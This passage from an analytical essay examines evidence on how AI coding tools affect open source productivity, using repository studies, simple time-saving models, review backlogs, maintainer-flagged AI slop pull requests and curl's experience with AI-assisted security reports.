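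Experienced developers made the gains, while people early in their careers saw no significant benefit. In the earlier version, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%, so heavy use did not guarantee more output. These findings agree better with those of Song and colleagues than with those of Xu and colleagues.

### Records from companies

Company records can link a developer's use of an AI tool to their pull requests, but they are harder to check because few outsiders see the data.

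*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is one of the more credible studies. It uses code and AI-tool logs from a company with a "2x" mandate. The company only supplied the data, and outside researchers analyzed it. They excluded comments by automated reviewers, which made up about half of all comment events and would have greatly inflated the measured amount of human review.

The paper's title gives the main conclusion, but the measurements have gaps. The company itself decided which pull requests to label as AI-written. The researchers also measured time from the first commit to the merge or closure. If a developer spends two hours directing an agent before committing anything, those hours aren't counted, and the data would show a large time saving that didn't happen.

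The largest 2026 dataset comes from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and so has a commercial interest in showing that companies need it. Its May 2026 panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual output gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. The figures are useful because no independent source covers as many companies, but they can't show that AI caused the changes.

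### Why large savings may add few commits

| Study | AI tool | How researchers identified AI use | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Copilot, 2021–2022 | GitHub's usage records | +5.9% merged pull requests, +2.1% per developer |
| Xu and colleagues | Copilot preview, 2021–2022 | Programming language | About +4% pull requests |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–2025 | Settings files | +2.6% commits, not significant |
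| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Agents as first AI tool | Visible adoption | +36% commits |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Agents after AI editors | Visible adoption | +3% commits, not significant |
| *Who is using AI to code?* | Any | Classifier | +3.6% code contributions |

A 52% saving on all work would double output, and no result in the table is close to that. But the survey's figure covers only time spent writing code, and a saving of that size may not show up in commit counts for several reasons.

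Partial adoption is the easiest to allow for. Let *u* be the share of code that AI writes, *w* the share of working time that goes into writing code, and *r* the time saved on the code AI writes. With hours fixed, output should rise by

1/(1 − *uwr*) − 1.

Using the *Science* paper's 29% for *u*, this gives:

| Share of time spent writing code | Saving on AI-written code | Expected rise in output |
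|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 18% |
| 40% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 23% | 52% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 3.6% |

A 52% saving in coding time would produce a 3.6% rise if developers spent 23% of their time writing code, and so would a 20% saving if they spent 60% of their time on it. Repository data can't show which explanation is right, because they include neither the share of time developers spend coding nor the share of that time AI saves. The model behind these figures is rough, since AI may write the functions that would have been quickest to write anyway.

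Unrecorded AI use shrinks the measured effect here, as it does in trials, but researchers can partly test for it. Of the 806 Cursor projects that He and colleagues studied, 382 showed signs that they might also use other AI tools. Cursor's estimated effects were only slightly larger in the remaining projects. This check can't detect chatbot use that leaves no files behind. Song and colleagues largely avoided that problem by ending their data in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared.

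Saved time can also go into private projects, learning or leisure. The cutoff study could track how maintainers moved between public activities, but not what they did outside them. For a volunteer, the whole benefit may be finishing the same work a few hours earlier, which would add no commits.

Slow review is a fairly weak explanation, at least for the early Copilot results. Song and colleagues counted a pull request if maintainers merged it at any time up to December 2023, a year after their study period ended, so a few extra days of waiting would rarely have excluded it. Review could still limit output if maintainers rejected more work or contributors gave up waiting. By 2026, reviewers may have been checking code less closely to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early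 2024, even on pull requests with no sign of AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's and review fewer of them, though some reviewing may happen outside GitHub.

The remaining possibility is that developers overestimate their savings. The small rises in commits are consistent with this, and METR's first trial gives an independent reason to suspect it. But a developer who saves two hours and spends them elsewhere leaves the same commit history as one who only believes they saved two hours. Public repositories can't distinguish the two because they don't record how long people worked.

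## From faster coding to finished work in a project

Suppose a developer spends 100 hours on a project, 30 of them writing code. If AI cuts the coding time by 52% and changes nothing else, the 30 hours become 14.4 and the total falls to 84.4 hours, a saving of 15.6%.

With several activities, the total saving is

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where each *w* is the share of time an activity took before AI and each *r* is the reduction in that activity's time. Programmers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would save this developer only 30%, because the other 70 hours would remain.

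The shares have to describe how developers divided their time before AI. This is easy to get wrong now because most developers who could log their hours already use AI. If a developer using AI spends 30 of 100 hours writing code, and AI cuts coding time by 52%, the same code would have taken 62.5 hours without it. The whole job would have taken 132.5 hours, so the saving is 24.5%.

### Adding the other activities

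The survey's respondents thought AI saved them time on other work too, including 44% of their review time and 19% of their discussion time. The table applies these estimates to two invented developers, a contributor who mostly writes code and a maintainer who mostly reviews it.

| Activity | Estimated reduction | Contributor's share of time | Maintainer's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 52% | 50% | 20% |
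| Reviewing changes | 44% | 10% | 40% |
| Discussing proposals | 19% | 15% | 20% |
| The other three activities | 19% to 52% | 25% | 20% |
| **Total saving** | | **38% to 46%** | **36% to 42%** |

The totals are ranges because the other three reductions could lie anywhere between 19% and 52%. The totals are much higher than 15.6%, and they depend little on how the developer divides the time, since respondents reported sizable savings on every activity. However the time is divided, the total reaches 52% only if every activity saves that much.

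These totals are also correct only if the six activities make up the whole job. If a fifth of the maintainer's time goes to work that AI doesn't speed up, such as calming an argument between contributors, the saving falls to between 28% and 34%. And each reduction is a self-estimate, so it has the same weaknesses as the 52% figure.

A bigger problem is that the formula holds the amount of work constant. That may be roughly true for someone fixing a list of bugs, but a maintainer's workload depends on how much other people submit.

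### Faster reviews, longer waits

Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts review time by more than 40%, yet 64% of maintainers on large projects told the Linux Foundation that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. One reason both can be true is that a contribution can take fewer minutes to review and still wait more days for a decision.

Suppose a maintainer spends five hours a week on reviews, at 30 minutes each, and keeps up with the ten pull requests that arrive every week. If AI cuts the time per review by 40%, to 18 minutes, the maintainer can review nearly 17 a week. But if contributors also use AI and submit 20 a week, the backlog grows by more than three a week. After 12 weeks, 40 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 17 days for review, far longer than before AI made reviews faster.

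Waiting can also take far longer than the time saved on writing code. If a change takes 2.1 hours to write instead of 4.3 but still waits in a queue for five days, the time from starting work to getting a decision falls by less than 2%.

Each extra round of review adds to the wait because the contributor has to respond. Hilary Carter, writing for the Linux Foundation, blames submissions that look clean at first but lack coherence, proper testing or an understanding of the project's architecture. A maintainer may need several exchanges to find out that the contributor can't explain the code.

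"Lengthened review cycles" most naturally refers to the time until a decision, but Rudra paraphrases the result as reviews taking longer. If maintainers meant that they now spend more minutes on each submission, the result is harder to reconcile with the 40% saving. Both could still be true if AI-written submissions are so much harder to judge that AI help recovers only part of the extra time.

### How many more submissions cancel the saving

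If AI cuts the time per review by a fraction *r* and the number of submissions grows by a fraction *g*, total review time is multiplied by (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*). It stays the same when *g* = *r*/(1 − *r*).

| Saving per review | Growth in submissions that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 44% | 79% |

With a 40% saving, a project's total review hours rise once submissions grow by more than 67%. That threshold drops to 25% if maintainers have overestimated the saving and the true figure is 20%.

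If the number of reviews doubled, the overall saving for the maintainer in the earlier table would fall from 36–42% to 13–20%. If it tripled, the maintainer would work 3–9% more than before AI, even if every estimate in the survey were right.

It is unclear whether real projects have passed the threshold. The Linux Foundation reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, have seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. These figures count a maintainer whose submissions rose by a tenth the same as one whose submissions tripled, so the 69% can't be compared with the 67% threshold.

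Other evidence suggests that the load on maintainers has grown. Xu and colleagues found that core contributors reviewed more pull requests after the launch of Copilot, which was then an early autocomplete tool. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found more pull requests in 2025 and a lower share merged, especially from one-time contributors.

### The estimate that a quarter is slop

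The survey's respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop, and 31% on large projects. Rudra rightly points out that this is an estimate from 111 respondents, not a count. It has many of the same problems as the 52% estimate, including self-selection and respondents giving too much weight to memorable cases.

The definition of the 25% is also unclear. Carter describes it as low-quality *and* AI-generated, but Zorz writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good patches written with AI and bad ones written by hand.

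The report's web page restates the estimate as "1 in 4 incoming pull requests" being slop. But the estimate is an average of maintainers' answers, which counts a quiet project as much as a busy one, so it can differ from the share of all pull requests. If nine projects each received 10 pull requests a month, 20% of them slop, and a tenth received 910, 70% of them slop, the average answer would be 25%, but 655 of the 1,000 pull requests would be slop. Real projects surely differ less than that, but maintainers of large projects reported more slop, and those projects presumably receive more submissions. If the respondents judged their own projects correctly, the share among all their pull requests is therefore probably above 25%.

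At these levels, slop alone would not cancel a 40% saving on reviews, assuming it takes as long to review as other submissions. If the number of other submissions stays the same and slop makes up a share *s* of the new total, the total grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). That is 33% when slop's share is 25% and 45% when it is 31%. The total would have to grow by 67% to cancel the saving, which would require a slop share of 40%.

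### Counting the slop that maintainers flag

A better way to study slop is to look at what maintainers did with real pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. Maintainers sometimes rename a pull request this way before closing it. Removing 173 false matches by hand left 1,786 flagged pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

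The number of flagged pull requests grew from 62 opened in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and it stayed above 320 in June and July. But they came from only 76 repositories. Two of these, Hugging Face's transformers library and a Python tool called click, accounted for about 42% of the flagged pull requests, while half of the repositories had fewer than five each.

This is far less slop than the survey estimated. If each of the 10,000 repositories received just ten pull requests a month, a quarter of those pull requests would be 25,000, about 75 times the number flagged in July 2026.

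The narrow search probably explains most of the difference. It misses bad pull requests that maintainers closed without writing "slop" on them, and Raskin and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they can't estimate how many they missed. Some of the growth may also come from more maintainers using the word. The count therefore neither refutes nor supports the 25% estimate, since the researchers did not calculate what share of all pull requests in these projects was slop.

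The study is more useful for describing the pull requests flagged as slop. The median one changed two files and 37 lines and received one comment. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%, and half of those closed without merging were closed within about six hours. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, which had the same median of two changed files but a merge rate of about 85%.

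Not every flagged pull request was necessarily bad. Maintainers flagged 117 because they looked AI-generated. In another 141 cases, the author had broken the project's rules on AI, which can happen with good code. Raskin and colleagues write that most flags came without a reason, but their breakdown lists only 439 such cases, about a quarter.

The quick closures suggest that each obvious slop submission takes a maintainer little time. Suppose a project receives 75 sound pull requests and AI cuts the review of each from 30 minutes to 18, saving 15 hours. If 25 slop submissions also arrive, a maintainer would have to spend 36 minutes on each to use up those 15 hours. Rejecting a 37-line change with a single comment rarely takes that long.

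Slop that maintainers don't recognize at once takes them longer to handle and is less likely to carry a label, so the study's findings apply mostly to the slop that takes the least time. The polished but badly tested submissions that Carter describes could easily take an hour each.

The flagged pull requests also give some idea of who was missing from the survey. Zorz reports that about one in five contributors surveyed never mention that they used AI, and very few admit to submitting AI-generated code unchecked. Among the flagged pull requests, 84.5% did not disclose AI use. Some respondents may have overstated how careful they are, but it seems more likely that people who submit slop don't often fill in Linux Foundation surveys. If so, the 52% estimate mostly reflects fairly careful developers, and the problems that careless ones cause appear only in the maintainers' answers.

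### Burnout and project rules

Burnout was the top concern among maintainers of large projects, but it was nearly tied with contribution quality, at 63% to 60% according to Rudra. If 60 of these maintainers answered, the gap would be about two people. Maintainers of smaller projects put code quality first. A single survey can't show a change over time, so this one doesn't support Carter's statement that burnout "has displaced" code quality.

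Even so, 63% is a large share, and hours alone may not explain it. Rejecting 20 careless submissions can be more tiring than spending the same time reviewing one interesting change. Newcomers also add to the work. According to Zorz, more maintainers told the Foundation that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less, so some of the time AI saves newcomers may be time that maintainers then spend helping them.

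Projects can limit the load on reviewers by changing their rules. Rudra reports that 35% of respondents said their project had a formal policy permitting AI, 10% said it banned AI contributions, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of pull requests an outside contributor can have open, or turn pull requests off. Such limits protect reviewers, but they will also keep some of the code that contributors write faster from ever reaching the project.

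### Better submissions at curl

The quality of AI-assisted work can also improve. curl is a widely used open source tool for transferring data over the internet. In 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project was overwhelmed by AI slop in its security reports. By April 2026, Zorz writes, Stenberg said the slop had stopped and curl was getting "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all made with AI's help.

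This is good evidence that AI-assisted submissions don't have to be bad, since it comes from someone who had complained loudly about them. Why they improved is less clear. Better models are an obvious possible reason, but curl had also changed its incentives. Raskin and colleagues cite a January 2026 article by BleepingComputer, a security news site, on curl's decision to end its bug bounty program, which paid people for finding security flaws. Without that money, people had less reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced.

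curl may not be typical either. Flagged slop in other projects was still rising that spring, and a security report is different from a pull request, because it describes a problem and doesn't necessarily include code to fix it. Better reports may not even mean less work for curl's maintainers. They can dismiss a bogus report, but a real flaw needs a fix, a test and a new release. That work makes curl safer, so a measure of maintainers' hours would record a cost and miss the benefit.

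### Where the saved hours go

Developers may use the time they save for work other than writing more code. Goodtech reports that 66% of respondents put some of it into reducing technical debt, meaning old shortcuts and outdated code that make later changes harder, and that 53% put time into automated tests. An earlier Goodtech article reports that 58% put time into learning. Only 16% said they spend less time on open source.

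The shares add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could choose several answers. This undermines Goodtech's claim that 66% of developers refuse to use AI to pile up new features, because a developer who cleans up old code can also build new features. The shares also don't measure hours, so a developer who spends ten minutes a week on tests counts as much as one who spends a day.

These choices greatly affect any measure of output. Suppose a developer used to complete ten pull requests in ten hours and now completes them in six and a half with AI.

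| Use of the 3.5 hours saved | Pull requests completed | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same work | 15.4 | +54% |
| One large cleanup of old code | 11 | +10% |
| Learning a new framework | 10 | None |
| Time away from open source | 10 | None |

All four rows start from the same 35% saving. Counting lines of code would be even more misleading, because a good cleanup often deletes code and a new test suite can add thousands of lines without giving users anything new. The answers help explain the small rises in output found in repository studies, though developers may also have saved less time than they thought.

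Some of these uses should bring benefits later. Tests catch mistakes before a reviewer has to, and cleaner code is easier for the next contributor to change, so a measurement taken a month after a developer adopts AI could miss much of the benefit. But this work has to reduce technical debt faster than AI adds to it. The code in the Cursor projects that He and colleagues studied became more complex and stayed that way, though the survey's respondents may be doing better with newer tools. Two thirds of the respondents are working on technical debt, quite possibly because AI has given them more of it.
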